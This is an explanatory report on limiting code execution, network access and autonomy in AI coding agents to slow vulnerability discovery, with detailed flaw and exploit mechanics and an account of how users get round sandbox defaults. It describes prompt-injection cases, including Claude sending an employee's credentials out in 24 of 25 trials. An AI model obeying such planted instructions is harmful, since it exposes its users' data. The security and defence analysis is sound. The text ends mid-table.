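# Limiting code execution, network access and autonomy in AI coding products to slow vulnerability discovery

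## How a vulnerability is found, and what the proposal would withhold

Vulnerability discovery is the search for flaws in software that someone could use to make it do what its owner does not want. Security researchers look for these flaws to repair them, while criminals and intelligence services look for them to break in. For decades both sides depended on a small number of skilled people, and in *A Human-Centric Approach to Software Vulnerability Discovery*, Votipka (2020) still expected human intelligence to remain necessary for the foreseeable future. Large language models, the AI systems behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude, now do a good deal of this work, because a model that reads and writes code well can also find its flaws.

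Companies sell these models to programmers in two main forms. In a chat window, the model answers questions about code that the user pastes in. In a coding agent, the software around the model, called a harness, opens files or runs commands at the model's request and returns the results, which the model uses to choose its next action. One proposal for slowing misuse is to keep selling both forms but withhold some of the abilities a bug hunter uses: running programs, reaching the network, and working for a long time without a person involved.

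### A length check with the wrong number

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a flaw that shows how small a vulnerability can be. For 17 years it was in the code that FreeBSD, an operating system for servers, uses to share files over a network. When a request arrives, the code copies part of it into a buffer, a stretch of memory with a fixed size. The buffer holds 128 bytes and the copy starts 32 bytes in, which leaves room for 96. The code checks the length before copying but allows up to 400 bytes, so a request can write up to 304 bytes past the end of the buffer. The sender chooses those bytes, and they overwrite memory that the machine uses to keep track of what to do next. In this case that was enough to take full control of the server from anywhere on the internet, without a password.

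A flaw like that is a vulnerability. It is also a zero-day as long as the software's maintainers do not know about it, because they have had zero days to fix it. An exploit is a program that uses a vulnerability to gain something, such as control of a machine. Many vulnerabilities never have an exploit written for them. Carlini and colleagues also describe a flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used video library, that lets a malicious video write a few bytes where it should not and crash the program. They think it would be hard to turn this flaw into a working exploit.

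### The stages of a hunt

Accounts of how people hunt for bugs describe similar steps. Teaching slides from the University of Maryland list them as gathering information, understanding the program, examining its attack surface (the places where outside data gets in), exploration, recognising a vulnerability and reporting it. *The Industrial Age of Hacking* adds a targeting phase, which divides a large system into pieces that a person can study one at a time. The order is looser in practice. *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (Nie, Guo et al., 2026) describes analysts who inspect evidence, form a hypothesis, run a tool, read the output and change their plan, and AI agents work in much the same way.

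The hunter first chooses where to look. Many files in a large project only define constants or do routine internal tasks, and never receive data from outside. Code that parses network traffic or handles logins is more likely to contain an exploitable flaw. The FreeBSD flaw, for example, was in the routine that authenticates clients.

The hunter then reads the code, following the outside data through it and asking what the programmer assumed about that data. A hunter who notices that the check allows 400 bytes but the buffer has room for only 96 has a candidate, which is a suspected vulnerability that nobody has yet shown to be real. Candidates often turn out not to be vulnerabilities, because another function may reject long requests earlier or the faulty line may be unreachable. The FreeBSD server, for instance, discards any request that lacks a valid 16-byte handle, so the hunter also has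 to work out how an outsider could get one.

Confirmation means showing that the candidate is real, usually by making the running program fail. The hunter starts a copy of the software, sends the overlong request and watches what happens. Corrupted memory does not always cause an immediate crash, so hunters often build the program with a sanitizer, a tool such as AddressSanitizer that makes the program stop and report when it misuses memory. A sanitizer does not help with a login page that lets people in without a password, because that flaw does not misuse memory. The hunter has to argue from what the page is supposed to do. The input or short program that triggers a fault is called the proof of concept, and other people can use it to repeat the failure. Some hunts begin at this stage, without a candidate, when a fuzzer feeds a program millions of random inputs and waits for one to crash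 it.

A confirmed flaw may still be trivial, so somebody has to judge its severity, which is difficult. In May 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, reported on 1,752 flaws in open-source software that its model Mythos Preview had rated high or critical and that reviewers, mostly at outside security firms, had then examined. The reviewers confirmed 90.6% of them as real, but only 62.4% as high or critical. The FreeBSD flaw could easily have been underrated. Compilers often place a guard value behind a buffer so that an overflow can be detected, and anyone reading the source code would have expected that guard to stop the attack. But FreeBSD's compiler settings add the guard only to functions that contain arrays of characters, and the programmers had declared this buffer as an array of integers. Carlini and colleagues noticed the gap only because the model had tried to write the exploit,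 so exploit writing is useful to defenders too.

*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) models what happens after a flaw is found as a race between attacker and defender, in which the attacker has the shorter path. The attacker only needs a working exploit to strike, while the defender has to write a patch, test it, ship it and wait for users to install it. Shipping the patch also helps the attacker, who can compare the old and new versions, see what changed and build an exploit that works against anyone who has not updated. According to the paper, this now takes hours rather than days or weeks.

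Defenders also have a backlog of candidate vulnerabilities to review. Anthropic's disclosure dashboard lists 37,966 candidates, of which outside firms had reviewed 6,376, about one in six, and confirmed 6,009. The company says human review is the step that limits the pace. An attacker doesn't have to clear such a backlog, because one usable flaw in the right program is enough.

The stages need quite different things from whoever does the work:

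| Stage | Running a program | Reaching a network | Working for a long time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing where to look | No | Only to fetch the code | In a large project |
| Reading and forming candidates | No | Seldom, to look up documentation | Yes, if there are thousands of files |
| Confirming | Usually | Only if the target runs on another machine | Sometimes, over many failed attempts |
| Writing a proof of concept | Yes, to check that it works | As for confirming | Sometimes |
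| Judging severity | Often | Seldom | Mostly the reviewers' time |
| Patching | Yes, to test the patch | To ship it | Yes, mainly in waiting for users |
| Exploiting | Yes, to develop the exploit | Yes, to attack someone else's machine | Often |

### Why limit the tools and leave the skill

Programming well and finding vulnerabilities take largely the same skill, so it would be hard to build a model that can do the first but not the second. Carlini and colleagues report that Anthropic did not explicitly train Mythos Preview for its security abilities, which followed from general gains in code, reasoning and autonomy, and that the same gains made the model better at patching. The FreeBSD flaw, for example, can be found by comparing a length check with the size of the buffer, as any careful code reviewer would do even without security in mind. The industry also treats the skills as linked.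 *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), published by the Frontier Model Forum, whose members include OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, lists the tests that members cite on cyber ability. One of these is SWE-bench Verified, which measures how well a model fixes ordinary bugs in open-source projects.

Researchers have tried to remove skills from models after training, a technique called unlearning. The Frontier Model Forum describes it as still largely experimental for cyber abilities. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, reports that nobody can currently certify that a deployed method has removed knowledge rather than hidden it, and that the tests closest to a real audit gave consistently negative results. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) likewise holds that a capability is extremely hard to remove once a base model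 has it, and recommends filtering the training data instead. Filtering has worked well for knowledge about chemical and biological weapons, where the dangerous documents are fairly distinct from other text. Bug finding has no obvious equivalent. A developer could drop published exploits and hacking tutorials, but models learn what a length check is for from ordinary code.

Anthropic experimented with selectively reducing cyber ability while training Claude Opus 4.7, which it released in April 2026, but it still added automatic blocks on high-risk requests. Two months later, it released one underlying model under two names with different safeguards, which left the model's cyber ability in place and varied only the access to it.

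A weakness of blocking requests is that their wording seldom reveals their purpose. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of "find vulnerabilities in my code", which could come from a maintainer about to write a patch or from a thief who has copied someone else's program. A limit on tools applies to both, so it doesn't require the company to judge intent. It is also easy to impose, because the harness, which supplies web search and the ability to run code, is ordinary software that a company can change without retraining the model. The security technologist Bruce Schneier argues in *The Anthropic “Fable” Saga Proves* (2026), on his blog Schneier on Security, that the harness matters as much as the model.

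### Three limits and three outcomes

The idea is older than the current models. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023) listed autonomy and tool use as separate settings that a developer can adjust before release. These settings determine whether the system carries out tasks or only answers questions, how long its chains of actions run, and whether it can browse the web or execute code. *Deployment Corrections* (2023) included "autonomy limits" and "tool use limits" among possible restrictions on models already in use, separate from any attempt to remove a dangerous capability.

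*Asymmetry by Design* (2025) applied the approach to cybersecurity and separated general controls, which are cruder and have side effects, from controls specific to cyber ability. It put rate limits in the first group and command-line access and tool integration in the second. For a coding product, the second placement looks wrong. Programmers use the command line all day to build and test their work, so removing it would be a very general restriction.

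Stated precisely, the proposal consists of three limits, and a company could adopt any one of them without the others.

1. No code execution. The model may read and write code, but the harness refuses every request to run a program. That rules out compilers, test suites, debuggers and sanitizers.
2. No network access. The agent works inside a sandbox, an enforced boundary on the files, programs and network addresses it can reach, and no address outside the sandbox is reachable. The agent cannot download a library, look something up or send a request to anyone's server.
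3. Limited autonomy. The company caps the autonomous run, the stretch of work in which an agent acts without a person approving or directing each step. The cap could be a number of steps or a number of hours. At the strictest setting a person approves everything.

The distinction between the three limits matters because they restrict different kinds of work. The search that found the FreeBSD flaw, for example, ran for several hours without human intervention, in a container that could run programs freely but had no internet access. Limits on code execution and autonomy would have affected that search, but a limit on network access would not have.

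"Slowing vulnerability discovery" can also mean slowing any of three steps: finding flaws, which produces candidates; confirmation, which separates the real candidates from the false ones; or exploitation. A model that cannot run code can still read it and give its user a list of unchecked candidates. The list's usefulness depends on its precision, the share of candidates that are real. An attacker can nearly do without confirmation if nine in ten are real, but would spend most of the effort on false ones if only one in twenty is. Running code matters more for exploitation. The FreeBSD exploit had to get more than 1,000 bytes of instructions through a 200-byte gap, which it did by spreading them over six requests, and it is hard to imagine anyone getting that right without testing it.

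The limits can delay the discovery of a flaw but not prevent it for ever. Carlini and colleagues expect language models to favour defenders in the end, as fuzzers did after similar worries, and are more concerned about the period before that. A delay helps only if defenders use it better than attackers do. In Landolt and colleagues' model, the defender's welfare depends on the gap in ability between the two sides, and their shared level matters little. Giving a new AI model to everyone or to no one opens no gap, but giving it to defenders first does. They estimated each side's abilities using a panel of language models in place of experts, so the direction of the result deserves more trust than its size. The result still counts against a version of the proposal that restricts both attackers and maintainers.

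Whether the limits are worth imposing depends on how much they would delay an attacker in finding, confirming or exploiting a flaw, and on what programmers and defenders would have to give up in the meantime.

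## Who runs the tools: chat, hosted agents, local agents and the API

The harness has to apply each of the three limits, so a limit's strength depends on who runs the harness. Anthropic and OpenAI sell their models through four channels: chat, coding agents that the companies host (hosted agents), coding agents that run on the customer's machine (local agents), and the API, which lets a customer's own software send text to a model and receive its output. The AI company runs the harness for chat and hosted agents, while the customer runs it for local agents and the API.

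### What happens when a model runs a command

A language model only produces text, so when a programmer says the model "ran the tests", a program on some computer ran them and passed the results back. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this exchange for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, using the example of a user who wants a diagram added to a project's README file.

1. The harness collects the user's message, some general instructions, a description of the working folder and a list of tools. One tool on the list, named "shell", runs a command and returns whatever the command prints. The harness sends all of this to OpenAI's server.
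2. The model's output is either a message to the user or a tool call, which is text in a fixed format that names a tool and the inputs for it. Here it names the shell tool and gives a command that prints the README file.
3. The harness reads the tool call, checks it against its own rules and runs the command as it would run any other program.
4. The harness adds the output to the conversation, labelled so that it matches the call, and sends the whole conversation back to the server.
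5. The model continues from there, often with another tool call. One request from the user can lead to hundreds of them. The loop ends when the model produces a message to the user.

A bug hunt uses the same loop. The command runs the program under test on a suspicious input and returns a sanitizer's report, or a few lines of normal output if the guess was wrong.

The tools in one session can run in different places. Codex gives the model a web search tool that runs on OpenAI's servers and a shell tool that runs on the user's computer. Users can add more tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting outside programs to a model. The Codex sandbox covers only the built-in shell tool, and according to Bolin, MCP tools have to enforce their own limits.

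A provider can withhold execution only where it runs or controls the harness. If commands run on the provider's own machines, it can stop running them, and the customer cannot override this. The provider can also remove the shell tool from software that customers install, but this works only while they keep using that software.

### Chat

Chat products can now use tools. Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat product, runs code for users on every plan, including the free one. According to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, the code runs on Anthropic's servers in a container, an isolated environment that lasts for one session. The code cannot reach the user's file system.

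Network settings depend on the plan, according to Anthropic's May 2026 help page *Create and edit files with Claude*. Users on individual plans start with access to approved sources of software packages and can turn it on or off. Enterprise plans have no network access until an account owner allows it. For Team plans, the page gives two conflicting defaults. Team and Enterprise owners can also give the container access to the whole internet, except for domains that Anthropic blocks for legal reasons. MCP connections work even when network access is off.

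Anthropic could end code execution in Claude.ai by removing the container. A bug hunter could still ask for a proof of concept, run it on another computer and paste the result into the chat. Doing by hand what the harness would otherwise automate is manageable for one crash, but very tedious for the hundreds of tool calls an agent can make in a single turn.

Anthropic already imposes something like an autonomy limit here. It sets caps, which users cannot lift, on how long a task can take and how long a user can keep one container. It says the caps are there "to avoid loops of malicious activity".

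### Hosted agents

A hosted coding agent works on a copy of the customer's code in a container or virtual machine that the AI company runs. Examples are OpenAI's Codex cloud and Anthropic's Claude Code on the web.

OpenAI's *Agent internet access* describes how Codex cloud handles network access as of May 2026. Each task has two phases. First, a setup script with full internet access installs whatever the project needs. Then the agent runs, by default without internet access. The setup script can use passwords and other secrets that the customer has configured, but OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* says the system removes them before the agent starts.

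The customer can turn on the agent's internet access for each environment, either for every domain or for a chosen list. OpenAI supplies a ready-made list of sites that programmers commonly download from. The customer can also allow only the kinds of web request that normally fetch data, and block those that send or change it.

This arrangement does little to hinder vulnerability discovery. A setup script that can install a project's dependencies can also install a compiler, a fuzzer and the program under test. The agent can then build and test the program offline, as Mythos Preview did with FreeBSD.

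In October 2026, OpenAI released a new Codex Cloud that can connect to more systems. Tailscale, which makes private networking software, was surprised to find that customers could use its product to connect the agent to their own internal systems. The agent can then open web connections to a company's test servers and internal services, and under Tailscale's default rules it can reach nearly everything on the private network. It cannot log in to machines over SSH, and nothing on the network can open a connection to the agent's machine. This access is useful to a company testing its own software because many of its live targets are on servers that cannot be reached from the public internet.

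Claude Code on the web has a looser default for network access than Codex cloud had in May. Anthropic's *Configure cloud environments*, as of July 2026, lists four levels of access: none, a "trusted" list (package sites, GitHub and cloud services), the user's own list, or everything. The default is the trusted list. At every level, outbound internet traffic goes through a relay (proxy) that Anthropic operates, which limits the rate of requests, filters content and records the names of sites the session looks up. A separate relay for GitHub lets the agent upload changes only to the branch it is working on.

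A provider could impose all three limits most firmly on hosted agents, because it owns the machine, runs the harness and can see the commands and network traffic. It could refuse to run any program, block network access permanently or stop every session after an hour.

### Local agents

Codex and Claude Code also come as programs that customers install on their own computers. The model stays on the company's servers, while the harness and every command it issues run on the customer's computer. Anthropic considers access to the user's files, command line and network necessary, since a coding agent is of limited use without it.

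On a user's machine, Codex has three main sandbox modes. In read-only mode, it can read files and answer questions, but needs the user's approval to edit anything or run a command. In workspace-write mode, which OpenAI recommends for folders under version control, it can edit files and run commands inside the project folder, with the network off. Full access, which has the word "danger" in its setting name, removes the sandbox. The operating system enforces the sandbox's limits, regardless of the reason the model gives for a command. But the user chooses the mode, and can also turn the network on in workspace-write mode.

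OpenAI has since begun replacing these modes with named profiles, which were still in beta in July 2026. OpenAI's *Permissions* lists three built-in profiles that closely match the older modes, and users can also write their own. The principle is still that users control the limits. *Inside the Codex sandbox* (Bolin, 2026), which described the design in November, has a subtitle that refers to "limits you control".

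Claude Code has a similar sandbox, but as of October 2026 it was off by default, according to Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool*. It also did not work on Windows unless the user ran Claude Code inside a Linux layer. The user sets which files and internet domains the agent's shell commands can reach, and the operating system enforces those settings. Once the user turns the sandbox on, the list of allowed domains starts empty, and a command that needs a new site normally has to wait for approval. The sandbox covers only shell commands. Claude Code's own tools for editing files and fetching web pages follow separate permission rules, and MCP tools on the user's machine run with the user's full access.

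Users who want more isolation can put the whole agent in a container or a virtual machine, and Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment* compares the options. They can also isolate only the commands that the agent runs. To make agents safer to use, Willison (2026), in *External sandboxes for coding agents*, released three prototypes that make a coding agent (Claude Code, Codex or Pi) run every command in a separate Linux sandbox, which can reach only the folders and sites that the user allows. The prototypes also show that the customer can decide where an agent's commands run without involving the company that supplies the model.

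To ban code execution in a local agent, OpenAI or Anthropic would have to ship a version without the shell tool, but the user could still run code in a terminal. Even where an employer has made Claude Code's sandbox compulsory, developers can run any command outside Claude Code with their usual access.

### The API

Local Codex's harness sends requests to OpenAI's Responses API, as any other company's software can. Bolin explains that OpenAI's server writes one system message in such a request and decides the order of the opening parts, while the software on the customer's side supplies the instructions and the list of tools.

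API customers can bring their own tools because the provider does not have to install or run them. A tool definition is only a few lines of text giving the tool's name, description and inputs. A bank can define a tool that looks up an account, and a security researcher can define one that runs a debugger. The provider receives the definition, returns a tool call and later receives text that the customer's software presents as the result.

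A provider might respond by accepting requests only from its own harness, but Anthropic's experience suggests that this would be hard to enforce. Claude Cowork, its desktop agent for office work, runs code in a virtual machine on the user's computer, and that machine has to be able to reach Anthropic's API. An outside researcher showed that a file containing hidden instructions and an attacker's API key could get Claude to upload the user's documents to the attacker's account. Anthropic fixed the problem with a relay inside the virtual machine, because on its servers a request from Cowork looks the same as one from any other API client. Special login tokens for a provider's own products would help somewhat, but a token identifies an account, and the provider would still be trusting a program on someone else's computer. The source code of one such program, Codex, is public.

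Rejecting every request that comes with a list of tools would be simpler, but it would break products that other companies have built on tool calls. It might also achieve little, because a tool call is text in an agreed format. If a model can write a command in an ordinary answer, the customer's software has most of what it needs to run that command.

The provider sees much of what passes through the API. Codex resends the conversation with each request, so OpenAI receives the tool definitions, the commands and the output that the harness returns. If a bug hunter's harness returns a sanitizer report, OpenAI receives it as readable text. OpenAI could screen for such reports and refuse to continue, slow the account down or close it. For some customers, OpenAI has agreed not to store their data, so it would have to screen their requests while handling them. A provider can also withdraw the tools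 it runs itself, such as web search, and choose which models the API offers. For example, according to OpenAI's *Codex Manual* as of June 2026, people who used Codex with an API key waited longer for new models than subscribers did.

The provider cannot tell from a request which machine ran the command, who owns the program under test or whether the output is genuine. Codex can keep a detailed log of commands and approvals, but the log is off by default and goes to a destination the customer chooses.

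This weakens limits on autonomy the most. OpenAI could count the tool calls in a conversation, but Codex replaces long histories with shorter summaries, and the count would restart with each new conversation. OpenAI also can't tell from a request whether a person read the previous result before the harness sent it. The provider can reliably count an account's total use, but a cap on that would also restrict a software company during a busy week.

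### Defaults and restrictions

The settings below come from documentation that the two companies published between May and December 2026.

| Channel and product | Who runs the commands | Who sets the network rule, and where it starts | Can the customer change it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat: Claude.ai | Anthropic | Anthropic sets the default: package sources on individual plans, off for Enterprise | Yes, except for Anthropic's blocklist; in organisations, the owner decides |
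| Hosted agent: Codex cloud (May 2026) | OpenAI | OpenAI sets the default: on during setup, then off | Yes, for each environment |
| Hosted agent: Claude Code on the web | Anthropic | Anthropic sets the default: a list of trusted sites | Yes, but traffic still goes through Anthropic's proxy |
| Local agent: Codex | The customer's machine | OpenAI sets the default: off | Yes, unless an administrator has locked it |
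| Local agent: Claude Code | The customer's machine | The user: no sandbox until the user turns it on, then no domains allowed in advance | Yes, unless an administrator has locked it |
| API with the customer's own tools | The customer's machine | The customer | Yes |

The answers in the last column suit the dangers the designers had in mind. One is prompt injection, in which somebody hides instructions in a web page or file and the model follows them as if they came from the user. In OpenAI's example, a bug report asks Codex to run a short script, which sends the project's latest change to a stranger's server. OpenAI also lists stolen code and passwords, malware, and software with unsuitable licences. *Codex agent internet access* (Willison, 2025) records that OpenAI listed these risks when it first gave Codex cloud internet access in June 2025. Willison approved of leaving access off by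 default, but pointed out that any of the 71 domains on the ready-made allowlist might offer a way to smuggle data out.

In a February 2026 internal security exercise at Anthropic, a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a prompt that looked like routine work but included an instruction to read the employee's cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 attempts with that prompt. Anthropic concluded that only limits on the files and network the agent could reach would have stopped it, because the instruction came from the user.

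In all these cases the user is the victim and has good reason to leave the protection on. But a default that users can switch off does not restrict someone who uses the agent to look for vulnerabilities in other people's software. At most, it delays them by the minute it takes to change the settings.

Anthropic designs for deliberate misuse by users, among other risks. In Claude.ai, much of the engineering protects the company's servers and keeps customers out of one another's containers. But someone who runs a video library in their own container until the library crashes threatens neither the servers nor other customers, so the isolation isn't meant to stop them.

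Sandboxes can work against limits on autonomy. Anthropic argues that a tight boundary lets people supervise less, and it offers a ready-made container so that Claude Code can run unattended. A product with a stricter sandbox may therefore run autonomously for longer.

Administrators can make many of these defaults binding on their users. They can make Claude Code's sandbox compulsory and lock its list of domains, or decide which Codex profiles their staff may select. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* describes the managed settings, network policies and logs that the company uses to govern its own developers. A person working alone is also the administrator, and so can change these settings themselves.

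Most of the restrictions that customers cannot remove are on the providers' own machines. These are the time caps and blocklist in Claude.ai and the proxy in front of Claude Code on the web. None of them prevents a user from running a program and watching it fail. Anthropic and OpenAI could add tighter restrictions in chat and hosted agents, where they control the machines. But if they sold the same model through an API with no comparable limit, a determined bug hunter could switch to the API by setting up a harness.

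## Finding flaws by reading code alone

Even with the strictest limits on code execution, network access and autonomy, a customer could still paste a file into a chat window and ask what is wrong with it. The more the answers help bug hunters, the less these limits can delay vulnerability discovery.

### What o3 found in the Linux kernel

The best-documented early case is from May 2025. Heelan (2025), in *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899, a remote zeroday vulnerability*, describes a test of OpenAI's o3 model on ksmbd, the part of the Linux kernel that shares files over a network through a protocol called SMB. Heelan sent questions to o3 through the API, with no tools and no agent software. (The number in the title comes from CVE, the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities.)

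The test began with a flaw that Heelan had already found by hand in the code that logs a client in through the Kerberos authentication system. That code can free the record describing a user, returning its memory to the kernel for reuse, while other code can still read the record. This kind of flaw, called a use-after-free, is dangerous because an attacker may be able to fill the memory with something else before the next read. To find this one, a reader has to work out how a client triggers the free, notice that some paths never replace the record, and realise that other parts of the server may still use it.

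The whole kernel does not fit into a model's input, and results get worse as the input grows, so Heelan wanted a rule that an automated tool could follow to select code. An SMB server has a function, called a handler, for each command that clients send. Heelan took the handler for the "session setup" command and the functions it calls, down to three levels of calls. With the code that receives requests and closes connections, the total came to about 3,300 lines. The known flaw required a depth of three levels, so Heelan's knowledge of it helped to set the rule. Heelan also helped o3 in the prompt by telling it to look for use-after-free flaws, explaining how ksmbd works and who might attack it, and urging it to report nothing rather than raise a false alarm.

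Heelan ran this 100 times with o3, which found the Kerberos flaw in 8 runs, reported no flaw in 66, and made 28 false reports. (These add up to 102, presumably because a few runs produced more than one report.) Claude Sonnet 3.7, an Anthropic model from earlier that year, found the flaw in 3 of 100 runs, and its predecessor never found it.

Anyone can make up for a success rate of eight in a hundred by repeating the question. If each run has an independent 8% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in *n* runs is 1 − 0.92ⁿ, which passes 90% at 28 runs. Those runs would also produce about eight false reports, which somebody would have to tell apart from the two or so real ones.

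Heelan then gave o3 the code for all the command handlers at once, about 12,000 lines. It found the Kerberos flaw in only 1 of 100 runs. At that rate, it would take about 230 runs to have a 90% chance of finding the flaw, but the rate is very uncertain because it is based on a single success. Another run reported a similar flaw that Heelan had not known about, in the logoff handler. Heelan estimated that there were about 50 false reports for every real one.

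A commenter on the post objected that Heelan, not the model, had made the discovery by going through mostly wrong reports, and that the new flaw closely resembled the old one. Both points are fair. Heelan replied that a model can produce 99% nonsense and still be useful, provided there is some way to check its reports. Heelan checked these reports himself, as an expert who had already found several flaws in ksmbd, and few people could do the same.

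### Why the text was enough

The new flaw, CVE-2025-37899, involves a client logging off while ksmbd is still handling one of its requests. For each logged-in client, ksmbd keeps a session record, which points to a second record describing the user. Version 3 of SMB lets a client attach a second connection to the same session. The client could then send a file-write request on the second connection and a logoff on the first at almost the same moment.

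1. One thread of the server starts on the write. It marks the session record as in use, but not the user record.
2. Another thread starts on the logoff. It waits for other requests on its own connection to finish, and ignores the second connection.
3. The logoff thread frees the user record and then clears the pointer to it.
4. The first thread, still working on the write, looks up the user record.

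If the lookup happens after the memory is freed but before the pointer is cleared, the thread reads memory that the kernel may have reused, and an attacker who controls the new contents may be able to take over the kernel. If the lookup happens slightly later, the thread follows an empty pointer and crashes. The official description, reproduced in Intruder's *CVE-2025-37899*, gives a variant in which the other connection is still attaching to the session.

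Every fact in this argument is in the source code: where the server frees the record, where it reads it, which requests the logoff waits for, and the missing mark on the user record. Running the server would also help less than usual, because the two requests must overlap within a very short window, and a test that sends them a moment apart will not trigger the flaw. Heelan describes no crash or exploit, so the case for the flaw rests on reading the code.

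The reading also showed that Heelan's own repair of the Kerberos flaw, clearing the pointer after freeing the record, was inadequate. The logoff handler already does that and is still vulnerable. Some of o3's earlier reports on the Kerberos flaw had contained the same repair, while others had described the problem with a second connection.

### Eight small models and one function

By April 2026 much smaller models could do some of this work. Anthropic had just used the FreeBSD flaw, the oversized copy into a 128-byte buffer, to showcase Mythos Preview. For *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort gave eight cheaper models the function that contains the flaw, told them that the function handles login data from the network and that the sender sets the length, and asked for a security assessment. Each model got one question and no tools. All eight found the overflow, including one that uses only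 3.6 billion parameters at a time.

Fort is chief scientist of AISLE, which sells an AI system for finding and repairing vulnerabilities and announced in October 2026 that it was joining Cohere, a developer of AI models. AISLE's argument that the system around a model matters more than the model also serves to promote its product, but Fort published the transcripts, along with results that fit the argument less well.

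One of these concerns a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, another operating system, in code that tracks which parts of a transmission have arrived. The code compares positions in the data stream using arithmetic that overflows when two positions are about two billion apart. A carefully chosen position can therefore pass two checks that should never both pass. The code then deletes every entry in a list and tries to write to the last one, which no longer exists. Only one of the eight models identified the whole chain. Another, Qwen3 32B, had correctly rated the FreeBSD flaw critical but called the OpenBSD code robust.

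A reader, Chase Brower, produced a more damaging result by giving one of the models the repaired FreeBSD function, which it still reported as vulnerable. Fort then gave the repaired function to six models, three times each, and 12 of the 18 answers reported a flaw that was no longer there. The most common mistake was the claim that a negative length would pass the new check, but the length is an unsigned number and cannot be negative. The original result of eight out of eight is therefore weaker evidence than it seems, because a model that flags everything would also have scored perfectly.

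In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) studied where such errors come from. They gave a DeepSeek model 30 pairs of C and C++ functions, each pair containing a vulnerable version and a repaired one, and it judged both correctly in only 10 pairs. Yet its statements about the code were almost always right. On short Python programs, none of its 337 statements about program structure was wrong. It made mistakes by leaving things out and by misjudging whether something mattered.

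Their main experiment gave eleven model configurations notes that supposedly came from an analysis tool. Notes falsely saying that a missing safety check was present lowered the detection of real flaws by up to 19 percentage points. Notes falsely saying that a check was missing did much less harm, because the models looked for the check and found it. Real source code contains many comments and function names that similarly suggest the code is safe. More reading can undo part of the damage. When the researchers had one model verify each note in a separate question, its accuracy under false reassurance rose by 12 percentage points, though a second model gained only about half as much.

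### From one function to a whole kernel

An obvious objection to the snippet tests is that someone had already located the vulnerable code for the models. Fort concedes that the results are an upper bound on how well the models would do in an unaided search, and that some prompts contained hints, such as a suggestion to consider what happens when numbers wrap round. To test this objection, Semgrep, which also sells code scanning, asked five models to find the vulnerability in a file, eight times each, first with the whole file and then with only the relevant function (*Needles and haystacks*, 2026).

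Given the whole FreeBSD file, only 2 of the 40 runs named the right function as the main finding, both by GPT-5.4. Claude Opus 4.6 named it in seven of its eight runs, but always after naming something else first. Given the function alone, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 described part of the mechanism every time. (Semgrep's text and tables give different results for DeepSeek R1.) No run earned the top grade, which required the size of the overflow or the 400-byte limit behind it, and that limit is set in another part of the code. The OpenBSD results followed the same pattern. Semgrep's summary, that the models found neither flaw without extremely revealing hints, is harsher than its tables support, since a function on its own is a modest hint. But the models did do worse with the whole file than with the function alone.

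AISLE responded by automating the selection. In *System Over Model*, Fort describes nano-analyzer, a Python program of about 1,700 lines that sends every file in a project through three steps. A model first writes a briefing on what the file does, where outside data enters and which buffers have a fixed size. In a second request, the program gives the model examples of common memory errors and asks it to find flaws. Further requests have the model try to disprove each finding, using text searches across the project. The program never runs the code it examines, and the model does not decide where to look next.

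With the scanner, six models found the known flaw in the whole 1,653-line FreeBSD file in 13 of 18 runs. GPT-5.4 found it in three of three runs, compared with two of eight when Semgrep asked a plain question. The samples are tiny and the scoring differed, because Semgrep required the flaw to be the main finding, while the scanner may list several. Still, the way of asking seems to explain much of the gap.

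Fort then ran the scanner on the entire FreeBSD kernel, roughly 35,000 files and 7.5 million lines, using GPT-5.4-nano, OpenAI's smallest model at the time. The scan took ten hours and produced hundreds of findings. Fort reviewed the 30 to 40 ranked highest, with help from coding assistants, and a number of them were real. The maintainer of FreeBSD's network file sharing confirmed one bug, close to the flaw that Mythos Preview had found. Another was a memory error about 26 years old in networking code. The scanner found it by reading the code, and AISLE then confirmed it by running a test that triggered the overflow under AddressSanitizer. In June, the FreeBSD Project's *FreeBSD-SA-26:41.libalias* (2026) credited Fort and two other teams with finding a missing length check in networking code. This fits the description of the 26-year-old error, but neither document identifies them as the same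 bug.

clearbluejar's *System Over Model, Tested* gives a better idea of the false-positive rate. It describes an outside test of the same scanner on about 50 FreeBSD files, using two models small enough for a home computer. Google's Gemma 4 31B produced 157 candidates, and 30 survived the scanner's own review. The tester checked all 30 against the source and found one real defect, a deadlock nobody had been looking for, which makes the precision about 3%. The scan missed the known overflow because the model invented a length check that the code does not contain.

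That miss turned out to be bad luck, as Gemma caught the overflow in all 17 repeat scans of the file. The false reports were harder to eliminate, but clearbluejar cut them from 30 to 5 by having the same model trace each finding back to a point where an attacker could reach it. This added step kept a correct report of the overflow in all five tests. The remaining findings still needed checking by hand, but one person can check five in an afternoon.

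### Following a program without running it

A model that cannot run a program has to work out what the program does by reading its code. *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs* (Chen, Bucur and colleagues, 2026) measured how well models do this on 400 cases from Python and C++ programs. Each case pairs a short run with a longer one. In one example, a loop repeats 5 times in the short run and 1,002 times in the long one.

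The best model, GPT-5.6 Sol with extended reasoning, predicted the final output correctly in 93% of the short runs and 77% of the long ones. When asked what values the program held partway through, or just after the loop ended, it was right about 65% of the time. With minimal reasoning, it scored 46% on the short runs and 8% on the values inside the loop. On one routine from a real software library, the best result by any model was 6 correct answers out of 120.

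Predicting what code will do without running it is harder still in large projects. *Can LLMs Reason About Runtime Behavior?* (Taherkhani, Abdollahi and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 12 real Python projects. The models could browse the code but not run it, and were asked what happens when particular tests run. The typical question involved nearly 4,000 executed lines. The best model, GPT-5.4, answered 37.7% of the questions correctly, but its score depended heavily on the kind of question.

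| What the question asks | GPT-5.4's correct answers |
|---|---|
| Whether a property holds across a set of tests | 81% |
| Which lines run inside one function | 70% |
| Which error occurs, and whether the program handles it | 64% |
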